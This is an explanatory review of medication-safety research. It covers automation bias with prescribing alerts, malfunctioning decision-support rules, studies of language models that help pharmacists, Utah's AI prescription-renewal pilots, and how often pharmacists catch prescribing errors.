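Clinicians can trust medication software too much, a tendency researchers call automation bias. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a clinician acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by cancelling a drug the patient needs because of a false alert. In an omission error, a clinician misses a real problem because no alert appeared.

Errors caused by missing or false alerts are hard to study on a ward. The software logs every override but not the alerts that should have appeared and didn't. The log also doesn't distinguish doctors who follow a false alert from those who follow a correct one. Experiments make these errors easier to identify because researchers can decide beforehand which orders are wrong.

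### An experiment with medical students

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested 120 Australian medical students, all in the last two years of their degree, for both kinds of error. Each student prescribed for nine fictional patients on a simulated ordering system. Each case had a short history and a list of three or eight drugs to order. One drug on each list was a clear error, such as a harmful dose or a dangerous interaction, and the students were supposed to leave it out. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

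For three of the patients, the software correctly warned about the dangerous drug. For another three, it missed the dangerous drug and falsely warned about a safe one. For the remaining three, it had no alerts, and the students knew this. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against the system's built-in drug reference.

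| Software | Students missed the dangerous drug | Students left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alert | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| No alert for the dangerous drug, false alert for the safe one | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Without alerts, the students missed about half of the dangerous drugs, and correct alerts reduced this to one in twelve. When the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug, they missed 78%, which was 29 percentage points more than without the software, so most of these misses would probably have happened anyway. By contrast, almost all the commission errors came from the software, since students rarely left out the safe drug without a false alert.

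The 29 points may overstate the effect of silence alone, because the missing alert always came with a false one. A student who had just removed a drug in response to an alert might well have assumed the problem in the case was solved. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed cases in which students believed the alerts were working but none appeared.

The results give a rough idea of how good the software has to be before it prevents more missed errors than it causes. Let *s* be the share of dangerous orders that trigger an alert. Then

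share of dangerous orders missed = 8.3% × *s* + 77.8% × (1 − *s*)

This equals 49.1%, the share missed without software, when *s* is about 0.41. Software that flags more than 41% of dangerous orders would have helped these students overall. If it flagged 90% of dangerous orders, they would miss about 15%, but half of those misses would come from the 10% without an alert. The calculation assumes that people trust all software equally. They probably trust accurate software more, and Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which highly accurate automation increased automation bias.

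Students could open the drug reference from the order screen, yet most of them still accepted the false alerts. In other experiments that Lyell and colleagues cite, some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. Training people about automation bias and prompting them to verify the advice have had little success. In the student experiment, neither the length of the drug list nor an interruption to calculate a dose made a clear difference.

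Experienced doctors would almost certainly accept fewer false alerts than the students did. Only seven of the 120 students had any training in electronic prescribing, and the group saw just a few alerts, which the researchers had described as highly accurate. Hospital doctors see thousands and override most of them. The omission errors may be more relevant to hospital practice, because doctors who have learned to dismiss alerts may still assume a prescription is safe when no alert appears.

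### Distrusting alerts and trusting silence

A clinician can develop both alert fatigue and over-reliance from the same experience. In the earlier example of 10,000 orders, 92% of the alerts were false, but only ten of the 8,920 orders without an alert were dangerous, so an unflagged order was safe 99.9% of the time. A doctor who used this software for a year would learn to expect an alert to be false and an unflagged order to be safe, and would usually be right about both.

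While the software works as designed, ignoring its alerts is a bigger danger than trusting its silence. At the students' rates, doctors would catch about five of the ten unflagged dangerous orders if they had no software, but only about two if they relied on it, so trusting silence would add about three missed errors in 10,000 orders. Ignoring every alert would add about 44, because doctors would miss that many of the 90 flagged dangerous orders on their own.

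The students in the experiment wrongly relied on the absence of an alert, but they also overrode 28 correct alerts. As their reason, they often entered what the patient was taking the drug for, such as "vomiting", or said that it was the patient's usual dose. Some gave the same sort of reason for overriding false alerts, so they apparently had trouble telling when the software was right.

Trust can also depend on the type of alert. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* draws on interviews with 15 clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital. One called medication alerts helpful. Another often disagreed with the alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and could not recall it ever revealing a new case. A third would tolerate false alarms about more serious dangers. A hospital therefore can't assume that clinicians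 who dismiss one alert are sceptical of the whole system.

### Alerts that stop working

The absence of an alert is reassuring only if the rule that should trigger the alert works. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists four causes of malfunction: faulty logic, wrong medical content, interface problems, and conflicts between alerts. A working alert can fail after a software release or a change in guidelines, workflow or hospital policy.

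Suppose an alert rule identifies a drug by its code in the hospital's drug list. The pharmacy gives the drug a new code, but nobody updates the rule. The rule still runs on every order and produces no error message, but it no longer matches the drug, so doctors who order it see no alert.

Software can fail to show an alert for a long time before anyone reports the problem. A doctor can see a false alert and report it, but will notice a missing one only if they know it should have appeared. The clinicians who most need the alert are the least likely to know when it should appear. A pharmacist who keeps correcting the same error might eventually ask why the software hasn't flagged it.

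In 2016, Adam Wright and his colleagues studied malfunctions in decision support software and concluded that they were widespread and probably much more frequent than earlier reports had suggested. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, an article on the legal consequences of faulty decision support, quotes their conclusion that hospitals' testing, monitoring and feedback were inadequate to detect malfunctions before they reached users. Clinicians may therefore be the first people able to notice a fault, even though they're supposed to be able to rely on the software.

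Some faults come from a single wrong entry in a list. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions at various health care organisations that caused false or missing alerts, though it doesn't show how common such faults are. A common cause was a list of routes that wrongly included some by which a drug does not reach the whole body. With such a list, a drug interaction rule might produce an alert for a skin cream that barely enters the blood. The same mistake could silence a reminder to order a drug the patient lacks, because the software would count the cream as that drug.

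A hospital can look for alerts that have stopped working by counting how often each one appears and investigating any sudden drop. Override rates don't reveal these failures, because nobody can override an alert that never appears. Counting also won't reveal a rule that has been wrong from the start. To find such a rule, someone has to enter faulty orders in a test copy of the system, as the pharmacists at the Sydney children's hospital did, and repeat the test after updates.

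### Pharmacists and language models

Ordinary decision support finds only the problems that someone has written a rule for. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text, can also read a doctor's notes and comment on a whole prescription. They might catch errors that no rule covers, but their own errors are harder to predict, so their usefulness depends on whether clinicians can use the good suggestions and reject the bad ones.

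Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, compared a model alone, pharmacists alone, and the two together. They wrote 40 complex fictional cases from 16 specialties, with 91 errors adapted from the records of a hospital in Singapore. A typical patient had 13 drug orders. Six pharmacists each reviewed seven or eight cases with the model's comments and a different set without them, and had an hour and a half for each set. An answer counted as correct only if it identified the problem, proposed a suitable remedy and posed no significant risk to the patient.

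The researchers first tested five models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, correctly identifying 51% of the errors, and Gemini Flash did worst, with 16%. Giving the models the hospital's drug guidelines helped all of them except Claude, so the pharmacists used the comments Claude wrote without them.

| | Errors correctly identified | Reported problems that were real | Serious errors identified |
|---|---|---|---|
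| Model alone | 51% | 35% | 52% |
| Pharmacist alone | 46% | 52% | about 44% |
| Pharmacist with model | 61% | 57% | 66% |

When the model worked alone, about two thirds of the problems it reported were not real. When a pharmacist worked with it, the share fell to 43%, which suggests that the pharmacists rejected many of the false findings and used some of the correct ones.

Pharmacists were worse at catching one common type of error, an unsuitable dose, frequency or duration, when they had the model's help. They identified 52% of these errors alone but only 43% with the model. Ong and colleagues note that dosing practice varies between regions and that the model had not been trained specifically on carefully selected or current dosing guidelines. A pharmacist who knew the local dose may have deferred to a wrong suggestion, or taken the lack of a warning to mean that the dose was acceptable.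 Either would be automation bias, but with so few pharmacists the decline could also be chance.

The combination had the best overall score, but the differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant (P = .38). Ong and colleagues still conclude that the combination did better than pharmacists alone. Their results make this plausible, especially for serious errors, but a larger study would have to confirm it.

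Together, the pharmacist and the model also identified only 61% of errors, fewer than they might have. If they missed errors independently, both would miss about 26% (54% × 49%), and a pharmacist who accepted every correct suggestion could identify the other 74%. Either the two tended to miss the same errors or the pharmacists rejected some correct suggestions, but it isn't possible to tell which from the published totals.

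The cases also differed from ordinary work in that they averaged more than two errors each, so the pharmacists had good reason to keep looking. On a ward, where most orders are safe, a pharmacist might pay less attention to what the model had not flagged. The errors came from records of pharmacists' interventions and from error reports, so the test probably included few that people usually overlook. Being good at finding those would do little to raise a model's score. All five models are now outdated, and newer ones may do better.

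Writing a prescription is harder than checking one. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, four still older models each wrote drug regimens for eight intensive care patients. A panel of seven clinicians found a median of 4.1 to 6.9 errors per regimen, depending on the model. Between 16% and 57% of the regimens contained a life-threatening recommendation. Those percentages don't indicate how current models would perform, but clinicians would have needed to check every line of those regimens.

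### Good advice that clinicians do not follow

In a randomized trial in working clinics, the main problem was that clinicians made too little use of good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) tested a language model that displayed a red alert when it classified something in a patient's record as incorrect or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged 918 to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

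Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of their decisions unjustified. Because clinicians ignored the advice in only 232 cases, they must have followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions. The published totals don't show how often clinicians followed the 42 poor recommendations, so they provide little evidence about automation bias.

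The trial found no statistically significant difference in prescribing between the clinics with and without the model. The adjusted odds of correct antibiotic use were 0.86 times as high with the model (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55), so the model could have made antibiotic use much better or much worse. Still, advice that experts mostly approve of won't necessarily change what patients receive.

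The clearest figures on wrong advice come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
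|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than the others, but their accuracy still fell by almost half. The researchers simulated the suggestions and chose the error rate, so the experiment can't show how often a real product would mislead its users. A mammogram can also be more ambiguous than a tenfold overdose. The lesson for drug checks is that experience only partly protects clinicians against wrong advice from software they have learned to trust.

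Language models could make the problem worse because they express wrong advice as fluently as correct advice. The review describes this as plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Ong and colleagues see the same fluency as an advantage because a pharmacist can ask a model to explain its suggestion in plain language. It is unclear whether such explanations help pharmacists spot wrong advice or just make it more convincing.

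### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In the studies above, a clinician always made the final decision. Utah is testing whether software can take over part of that role. In January 2026, the state launched a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions.

According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), patients using Doctronic's system confirm their identity online and answer questions about their drugs and medical history. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it transfers the patient to a Doctronic doctor. It is not allowed to start new drugs, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

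Doctronic's pilot of AI prescription renewals in Utah began with physician review, although Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, published at the launch, described renewals without physician involvement. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases, each with less physician review than the last. In July 2026, physicians were still reviewing every order, but the company expected to move to automatic renewals soon. The pilot's initial term ran until October 2026, and the state had to decide whether to extend it.

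A newer pilot goes further by letting software issue first-time prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health began offering these on 5 October. Its app analyses a scan of the patient's face, scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. Here too, physicians review less as the pilot continues.

| Stage | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
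|---|---|---|
| First | A physician approves each one before it goes to the pharmacy | A physician reviews those for the first 100 patients before they go out |
| Second | A physician reviews them soon after the system issues them | A physician reviews those for the next 400 patients weekly, afterwards |
| Third | Physicians review a random sample | A physician reviews at least 10% once a month |

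Only the first stage reliably allows a physician to intercept an error. By the time of a weekly review, the patient may have been using the wrong cream for several days. A physician who reviews a 10% sample would never see nine out of ten wrong prescriptions. Sampling is better at revealing recurring faults. If the software made the same error for 20 patients in a month, a 10% random sample would have about an 88% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰), though the reviewer would still have to recognise the error.

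TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports Doctronic's results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, the results are roughly as follows.

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
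|---|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| System passed the request to a physician | 193 | 87 | 280 |

The 65 renewals matter most for safety, because in a later phase the system could have sent them straight to the pharmacy. The physicians wanted more information first, such as laboratory results, so the renewals weren't necessarily wrong. In an earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that nobody had notified the state of a serious safety incident, and that Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have good evidence of benefits.

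Some of the 9% disagreement may be normal variation between doctors. The State of Utah reported, in early data for its medical board, that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. But the physicians judged the recommendations from information the system had gathered. If it failed to ask about a new symptom, they might not have known that anything was missing. If they saw the recommendation before forming their own opinion, automation bias could also have raised the agreement rate. A stricter test would have physicians interview some of the patients themselves without seeing the system's recommendation.

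Doctronic can move a group of drugs to the second phase only after 250 renewals in that group and with the state's approval, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The earlier threshold was 250 renewals in total. The new rule is much better because good results with one kind of drug are weak evidence about another. Even so, 250 renewals are too few to reliably detect rare harm. If none of them contained a serious error, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. The state has also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which controls the heart's rhythm.

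In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also objected on medical grounds that a renewal is also a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects or new interactions. The state refused, mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason to continue the first phase, but it doesn't answer the objection to the later phases.

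Utah is nevertheless extending the approach. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes another refill service, from August AI, in which licensed prescribers will at first review refills in advance and later only in retrospect. Two large health systems have also signed agreements for future pilots. Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) identifies them as Intermountain and University of Utah Health.

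Several human checks would remain in Doctronic's later phases. Patients can ask for a physician at any time, and they must see a clinician in person or by video after a limited number of refills. The system also has to pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician. But patients may not know that anything is wrong, and the system can only pass on problems it has detected.

When a company's chatbot renews a prescription, the pharmacist is the main professional who could still stop an unsuitable renewal before the patient receives the drug. Pharmacists can refer any of these renewals to a physician at the company. They can also check things that a chatbot cannot, such as the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug (Drug Topics, 2026). However, every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, even if no physician has looked at it, so pharmacists may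 trust it too much.

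## Pharmacists reviewing electronic orders

After a prescriber enters an order and deals with any alerts, a hospital pharmacist is usually the next person to check it. Caruba, Colombet and colleagues (2010), in *Chronology of prescribing error during the hospital stay*, describe this check at a large teaching hospital in Paris. The pharmacist goes through a patient's list of orders line by line, checking the dose, unit, route, timing and, for intravenous drugs, the preparation instructions. The pharmacist then looks for interactions across the whole list. The same software shows laboratory results and the patient's record, so the pharmacist can see, for example, that a normal dose is too high for someone with failing kidneys.

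The pharmacist marks each line "accepted" or "refused" and can attach a comment or telephone the doctor instead. The doctor sees the mark beside the order but has to click on it to read the comment, and can ignore the pharmacist's advice. A doctor who agrees cancels the line and enters a new one. French pharmacists can't correct an order themselves, except to replace a product with another that contains the same drug.

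Pharmacists don't always review an order before the first dose. The Paris pharmacists worked from Monday to Friday in 2007, so they saw Saturday's orders on Monday, if those orders were still active. Doctors on 17 wards ordered by computer, and pharmacists reviewed the orders daily on seven of those wards, twice a week on another seven, and not at all on the remaining three.

Pharmacists with limited time have to decide whose orders to read first. *The impact of implementing a hospital electronic prescribing and administration system* (McLeod, Karampatakis and colleagues, 2019) describes an English teaching hospital where pharmacists began with new patients and those about to go home. This makes sense because Caruba and colleagues found that 51% of new prescribing errors occurred on the day of admission and 80% within the first three days. But patients in the middle of their stay get fewer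 reviews as a result.

McLeod and colleagues observed seven pharmacists on two wards for 117 hours, before and after the hospital introduced electronic prescribing. Afterwards, reviewing inpatients' drugs took 16 minutes longer per ten patients, partly because pharmacists now had the notes and test results on the same screen and read more of them. The share of their time spent with patients and visitors fell from 5% to 2%.

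Doctors also began asking the pharmacists to enter changes for them. One pharmacist said that on ward rounds the drug chart screen "is only really looked at by us". A pharmacist who enters a doctor's spoken order may mishear it, and the pharmacist is also the person who would normally catch that mistake. The pharmacists believed medication errors had become more common, but McLeod and colleagues interviewed only six of them, about seven weeks after the launch, and did not count errors.

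### How often pharmacists intervene

*Pharmacists' Interventions on Electronic Prescriptions from Various Specialty Wards* (Ooi, Zainal and colleagues, 2021) reports 11,922 interventions on 357,760 electronic prescriptions in one year at a Malaysian public hospital, a rate of 3.3%. Each intervention was a pharmacist's proposal to change the treatment, and prescribers accepted 95.5% of them. Of the interventions, 58% concerned the choice of drug, 19% the dose, 14% the frequency and only 0.03% drug interactions. The pharmacists may have thought most interactions were not worth raising with the prescriber, or the software may already have dealt with the worst ones.

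The intervention rate was 6.2% on wards with their own pharmacist and 1.0% on wards whose prescriptions went to a pharmacist elsewhere. If problems were equally common on both kinds of ward, the distant pharmacists raised only about one in six of the problems a ward pharmacist would have raised. The true gap is probably smaller, because hospitals tend to place pharmacists where treatment is most complicated. Even so, a pharmacist who joins the ward round knows why the patient is there and what the doctors intend, which is often not clear from the order alone.

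Intervention rates at other hospitals vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Caruba and colleagues found new errors in 0.9% of order lines, but they counted an order again on every day it ran, so a three-day order with one error added three lines and one error. Pharmacists at an English hospital intervened on 8.5% of orders for patients going home. Ooi and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which the figure reached 45.1%. They point out that some interventions result from hospital policy or a drug shortage rather than a prescriber's mistake.

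### Why doctors accept pharmacists' proposals more often than alerts

Prescribers in Malaysia accepted more than 95% of the pharmacists' proposals, whereas clinicians typically override 80% to 90% of interaction alerts. Pharmacists decide which problems are worth raising, while alerts appear whenever a rule matches, so the difference doesn't show that doctors trust people more than software.

The earlier example of 10,000 orders shows how much this filtering can affect acceptance rates. The software produced 1,080 alerts, of which only 90 were right, so a doctor who judged every alert correctly would accept 8.3% of them. Suppose the alerts go to a pharmacist instead, who recognises 980 of the 990 false alarms and calls the doctor about the other 100 orders. The same doctor would now accept 90% of the pharmacist's proposals, even though the software and the dangerous orders are unchanged.

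A high acceptance rate also doesn't prove that the proposals were right. No panel reviewed the interventions in Malaysia, and a busy doctor may agree to a harmless change to end the conversation.

How a pharmacist delivers a message also matters. In 2007, Caruba and colleagues followed up 96 messages that pharmacists in Paris had posted in the ordering software about new errors. The next day, 50 of the errors (52%) remained uncorrected. The ward was the best predictor of whether doctors would ignore a message, followed by the type of drug or error. Doctors corrected 14 of 22 drug omissions but only 3 of 13 drug interactions. They left 14 of the 21 significant or serious errors uncorrected (67%), compared with 36 of the 75 milder ones (48%), though this difference could be due to chance.

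Doctors ignored half of the messages, even though a pharmacist had already screened them. The results come from 24 doctors, so the habits of a few may have shaped them. No one assessed whether the doctors had good reasons to keep their orders.

*The impact of interventions by pharmacists* (Loustalot, Berdot and colleagues, 2019) examined 2,141 interventions from 2015 and 2016 at the same hospital. By then pharmacists took part in ward rounds and usually spoke to the doctor.

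| How the pharmacist raised the problem | Interventions | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person or by telephone | 1,485 | 1,263 | 85% |
| Through the ordering software | 656 | 324 | 49% |
| Total | 2,141 | 1,587 | 74% |

After adjustment for factors such as ward type and the problem's potential severity, the odds of acceptance were still about 83% lower for messages sent through the software. Part of the gap may come from how the hospital recorded the outcome. Doctors couldn't reply to comments in the software, so the records didn't distinguish a doctor who had a good reason to keep the order from one who had never read the comment. Pharmacists may also have telephoned when they were most certain they were right. Still, 49% is close to the 48% of errors that doctors corrected in 2007, which suggests that a written message from a pharmacist has some of the weaknesses of an automated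 alert.

An assessment ten years before Loustalot and colleagues' study found an acceptance rate of only 23%. At that time, pharmacists worked in the pharmacy and did not attend rounds. Even written messages were accepted twice as often in 2015–2016, so speaking to doctors can't explain the whole improvement. Doctors may take a comment more seriously when they know the pharmacist who wrote it. Acceptance was also higher on medical wards (79%) than on surgical wards (64%), where doctors are often in the operating theatre and harder to reach.

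### Errors that software would not have stopped

Pharmacists would add little if they caught only the errors that good ordering software prevents. Bobb, Gleason and colleagues (2004) examined this in *The Epidemiology of Prescribing Errors*, at a 700-bed teaching hospital in Chicago that was preparing to replace handwritten orders. For one week in 2002, the hospital's pharmacists kept every order with an error they had to correct, collecting 1,111 errors in 17,808 orders (6.2%). The investigators considered 342 of these clinically significant, meaning the patient would have needed extra monitoring or would probably have come to harm.

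The investigators then judged whether computerized ordering would have prevented each error. They rated prevention "likely" if a basic system would stop the error, such as a missing route, and "possible" if stopping it required more advanced decision support, such as adjusting the dose to the patient's kidney function. The table gives their ratings for the clinically significant errors.

| Type of error | Errors | Likely preventable | Possibly | Unlikely |
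|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 134 | 20% | 52% | 28% |
| Frequency | 69 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Wrong or unspecified formulation | 32 | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Drug allergy | 22 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Wrong or unspecified drug | 22 | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| Omitted drug | 16 | 31% | 25% | 44% |
| Duplicate drug | 12 | 0% | 83% | 17% |
| All clinically significant errors, including other types | 342 | 30% | 46% | 24% |

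A basic system would probably have stopped 80% of the harmless errors but only 30% of the significant ones. This fits early tests of order entry, in which errors fell much more than injuries did.

Many of the errors that software was unlikely to stop came from missing information about the patient. In one case, a patient had been taking 400 mg of ritonavir, an antiviral drug, twice a day at home, and the doctor ordered 200 mg. Software can't catch this discrepancy without a record of what the patient takes at home. Another doctor ordered carmustine, a cancer drug, without stating that the patient should get it only if unable to swallow a different drug. The pharmacist had to find out what the doctor meant.

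The "possibly preventable" errors are the hardest to interpret because preventing them would often require alerts, and the studies of overrides suggest that doctors would have dismissed many of those alerts. However, current software can use more patient data than the systems available in 2002, so some errors in the "unlikely" column might now be preventable.

Bobb and colleagues also noticed that computerized ordering could remove a safeguard. Doctors admitting a patient sometimes wrote only the name of a drug because the patient didn't know the dose. The incomplete order prompted a nurse or pharmacist to find out the rest. If software rejects incomplete orders, the doctor may put off entering the drug and then forget it, and nobody else will know that the patient needs it.

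The pharmacists who collected the errors saw the study as a measure of how their work kept patients safe, which may have encouraged them to look harder than usual. The investigators who rated the errors were helping to design the hospital's new system. More importantly, the study covers only errors that pharmacists caught. It shows which of those errors software would have missed, but not how many others software might have caught that the pharmacists missed.

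### Errors that came from the software

Pharmacists also correct errors that probably would not have happened on paper. One French order was for 150 ampoules of ketoprofen, a painkiller, per day instead of 150 mg, a mistake almost any pharmacist would notice.

In *Characteristics of pharmacist's interventions triggered by prescribing errors* (2021), Videau, Charpiat and colleagues studied interventions that hospital pharmacists had recorded in Act-IP, a French national database. In the manuscript submitted for peer review, they report 331,678 interventions from 319 hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Pharmacists had marked 27,058 of these (8.2%) as related to the electronic system. The most common problem was an excessive dose, followed by departures from guidelines or the hospital's drug list.

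Doctors accepted 78.9% of the interventions on system-related errors and 67.6% of the others. Videau and colleagues suggest that doctors more often considered the system-related errors serious. A simpler explanation is that these errors are easier to admit. A doctor who meant to order 150 mg has no reason to defend an order for 150 ampoules, but may have reasons for choosing a drug the pharmacist objects to.

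System-related errors made up 5.5% of interventions at hospitals whose software had official French certification and 9.4% at hospitals whose software did not. Videau and colleagues conclude that certified systems lead to fewer prescribing errors, but the data don't establish this because they are shares of interventions, not rates per order. If pharmacists at hospitals with certified software recorded more interventions of other kinds, the share would be lower even if the number of system-related errors were the same.

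The marking is also unreliable. Pharmacists at 87 of the 319 hospitals marked no interventions as system-related, although it's unlikely that the software at all of them was harmless. Senior pharmacists marked 9.2% of their interventions this way and trainees only 5.4%, perhaps because recognising such an error requires knowing how the doctor's screen works.

*Pharmacists' interventions in prescribing errors at hospital discharge*, a 2010 study, covered 7,920 orders for 1,038 patients leaving a 904-bed hospital in England over four weeks in 2008. It found errors in 630 orders (8.0%), affecting one patient in five. A senior pharmacist judged 279 of the faulty orders (44.3%) to be computer-related, with other staff helping to settle disagreements. These errors were less severe on average than the other errors.

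The English pharmacists corrected 524 of the 630 faulty orders (83%) without referring to a doctor. They also entered 208 orders for drugs that doctors had left out. Correcting an order directly takes less time than calling the doctor, and it doesn't depend on the doctor acting on the pharmacist's advice. But if the pharmacist has misunderstood the treatment plan, the doctor may not learn of the change. Of the 630 faulty orders, 18 were serious, which suggests that most needed only a routine correction.

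At a hospital in Paris, the share of errors that pharmacists attributed to the software fell from 49% to 14.7% over ten years. Loustalot and colleagues credit better knowledge of the system. The hospital trained new doctors every semester, and pharmacists helped them enter orders during rounds. The smaller share doesn't show how much the number of software-related errors fell, because pharmacists on rounds may also have found more errors of other kinds. Nearly three quarters of the remaining software-related errors were doses that were too high or too low. Unlike in England, the software-related errors were about as severe as the others, and they included five of the 42 potentially life-threatening errors.

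The three estimates of 8%, 15% and 44% can't be used to rank the systems. In France, the pharmacist who recorded an intervention also decided whether the software was to blame, whereas in England a senior pharmacist later reviewed every error. The English orders were also all for discharge, when a doctor has to turn a hospital drug list into one for home and can easily leave something out.

### Prescriptions sent to community pharmacies

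A pharmacist outside a hospital usually knows less about the patient and can't walk over to the prescriber. The prescription also passes between two computer systems that may not match. *A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing on Pharmacists* (Farghali and Borycki, 2024) covers ten studies of community pharmacies, six of them from the United States. All ten described new kinds of error with electronic prescriptions, although pharmacists no longer had to decipher handwriting.

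Pharmacists most often stepped in because of a problem with the directions for taking the drug. A prescriber might choose "one tablet daily" from a menu and then type "take two for the first week" in a notes field. The pharmacist has to notice the note, work out which instruction the prescriber meant, and change the label. The end of the instructions may also be cut off if the pharmacy's text field is shorter than the prescriber's.

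Drug names can also differ between the two systems, so pharmacy staff sometimes had to select the product again by hand, which brings back some of the risk of copying errors that electronic prescribing was supposed to remove. Other prescriptions had the wrong quantity, which might not match the directions, or went to the wrong pharmacy. Farghali and Borycki did not assess the quality of the studies, several of which relied on pharmacists' opinions, so their review identifies these problems without establishing how often they occur.

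Many queries reveal no error. *Details of oral anticancer drug prescription audits by community pharmacists* classified 384 queries about oral cancer drugs. Of these, 172 (45%) involved no error and 19 (5%) involved a potentially lethal one, such as the wrong length of treatment. The unnecessary queries took time, but with drugs this dangerous, finding the 19 may justify it.

### How many errors nobody catches

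None of these counts gives an interception rate, because pharmacists can record only the errors they catch. To estimate the errors they miss, researchers have to re-examine the orders, including those that staff accepted. Two Australian studies did this and looked in the records for signs that anyone had detected each error.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015), in *What are incident reports telling us?*, studied two teaching hospitals in Sydney. Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, did a similar audit at two children's hospitals, using data from 2016 to 2020. The table compares the errors that the auditors considered most dangerous. In the first study, these were errors likely to harm the patient, and in the second, they were "potentially serious" errors.

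| | Sydney teaching hospitals | Children's hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records audited | 3,291 | 7,785 |
| Dangerous prescribing errors found | 539 | 2,224 |
| Detected by staff | 118 (21.9%) | 580 (26.1%) |
| Not detected | 421 (78.1%) | 1,644 (73.9%) |
| Reported as incidents | 7 (1.3%) | 25 (1.1%) |

Staff detected at most about a quarter of the dangerous errors. The figures cover all staff, so pharmacists caught no more than that. Staff reported at most about 6% of the errors they detected in the first study and 4% in the second.

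Staff detected an even smaller share of the errors that harmed a child, seven of 40 (17.5%, 95% confidence interval 8.7% to 31.9%). An error that someone corrects before the first dose can't injure the patient, so this group excludes the most successful catches, and its low detection rate isn't evidence that staff overlook the worst errors. The rate for potentially serious errors is a better guide to how well the checks work.

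The audits probably missed some catches that left no trace in the records. In Boston in 1993, investigators who also asked the staff found that 48% of ordering errors were intercepted, though the two studies defined dangerous errors differently. The true share may lie between the two results, but in both, at least half of the errors that researchers knew about got past the staff.

A hospital can therefore have a high acceptance rate even if its pharmacists detect few of the errors. Suppose pharmacists had made all 118 catches at the Sydney teaching hospitals, and doctors had accepted 95.5% of their proposals, as in Malaysia. The pharmacists would have corrected about 113 errors, or only 21% of the 539 dangerous ones.

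Counts of pharmacists' interventions also include work that doesn't stop an error, such as queries that reveal no mistake and changes to a cheaper brand or a product in stock. *Descriptive Analysis of Inpatient Pharmacist Interventions at a Tertiary Care Military Hospital*, from Saudi Arabia, includes orders that doctors had placed in the wrong section of the software, such as an intravenous drug in the section for oral ones. These orders need correcting, but the drug and dose may be suitable. A pharmacist may also correct a weekend order on Monday, after the patient has had several doses.

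Ooi and colleagues acknowledge that busy pharmacists probably did not record everything, and in Paris a comment on an order did not always lead to a recorded intervention. A log can therefore understate how much pharmacists do while also making it seem that fewer errors get through than really do.

A hospital can't tell from the number of pharmacist interventions whether prescribing has become safer. A fall may mean that doctors are making fewer errors or that pharmacists have less time to find them. To distinguish the two, reviewers would have to re-examine a random sample of the orders that pharmacists had approved, without knowing what the pharmacists had decided. If they found five dangerous errors in 1,000 approved orders, a hospital that approved 300,000 orders a year could expect its pharmacists to miss about 1,500 a year.

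## Dispensing errors, pharmacy robots and drug cabinets

After a pharmacist approves an order, someone still has to pick the right product from thousands in stock. A mistake here can turn a correct order into a wrong dose, so most hospital pharmacies check the drug itself as well as the order.

### How a dose is filled

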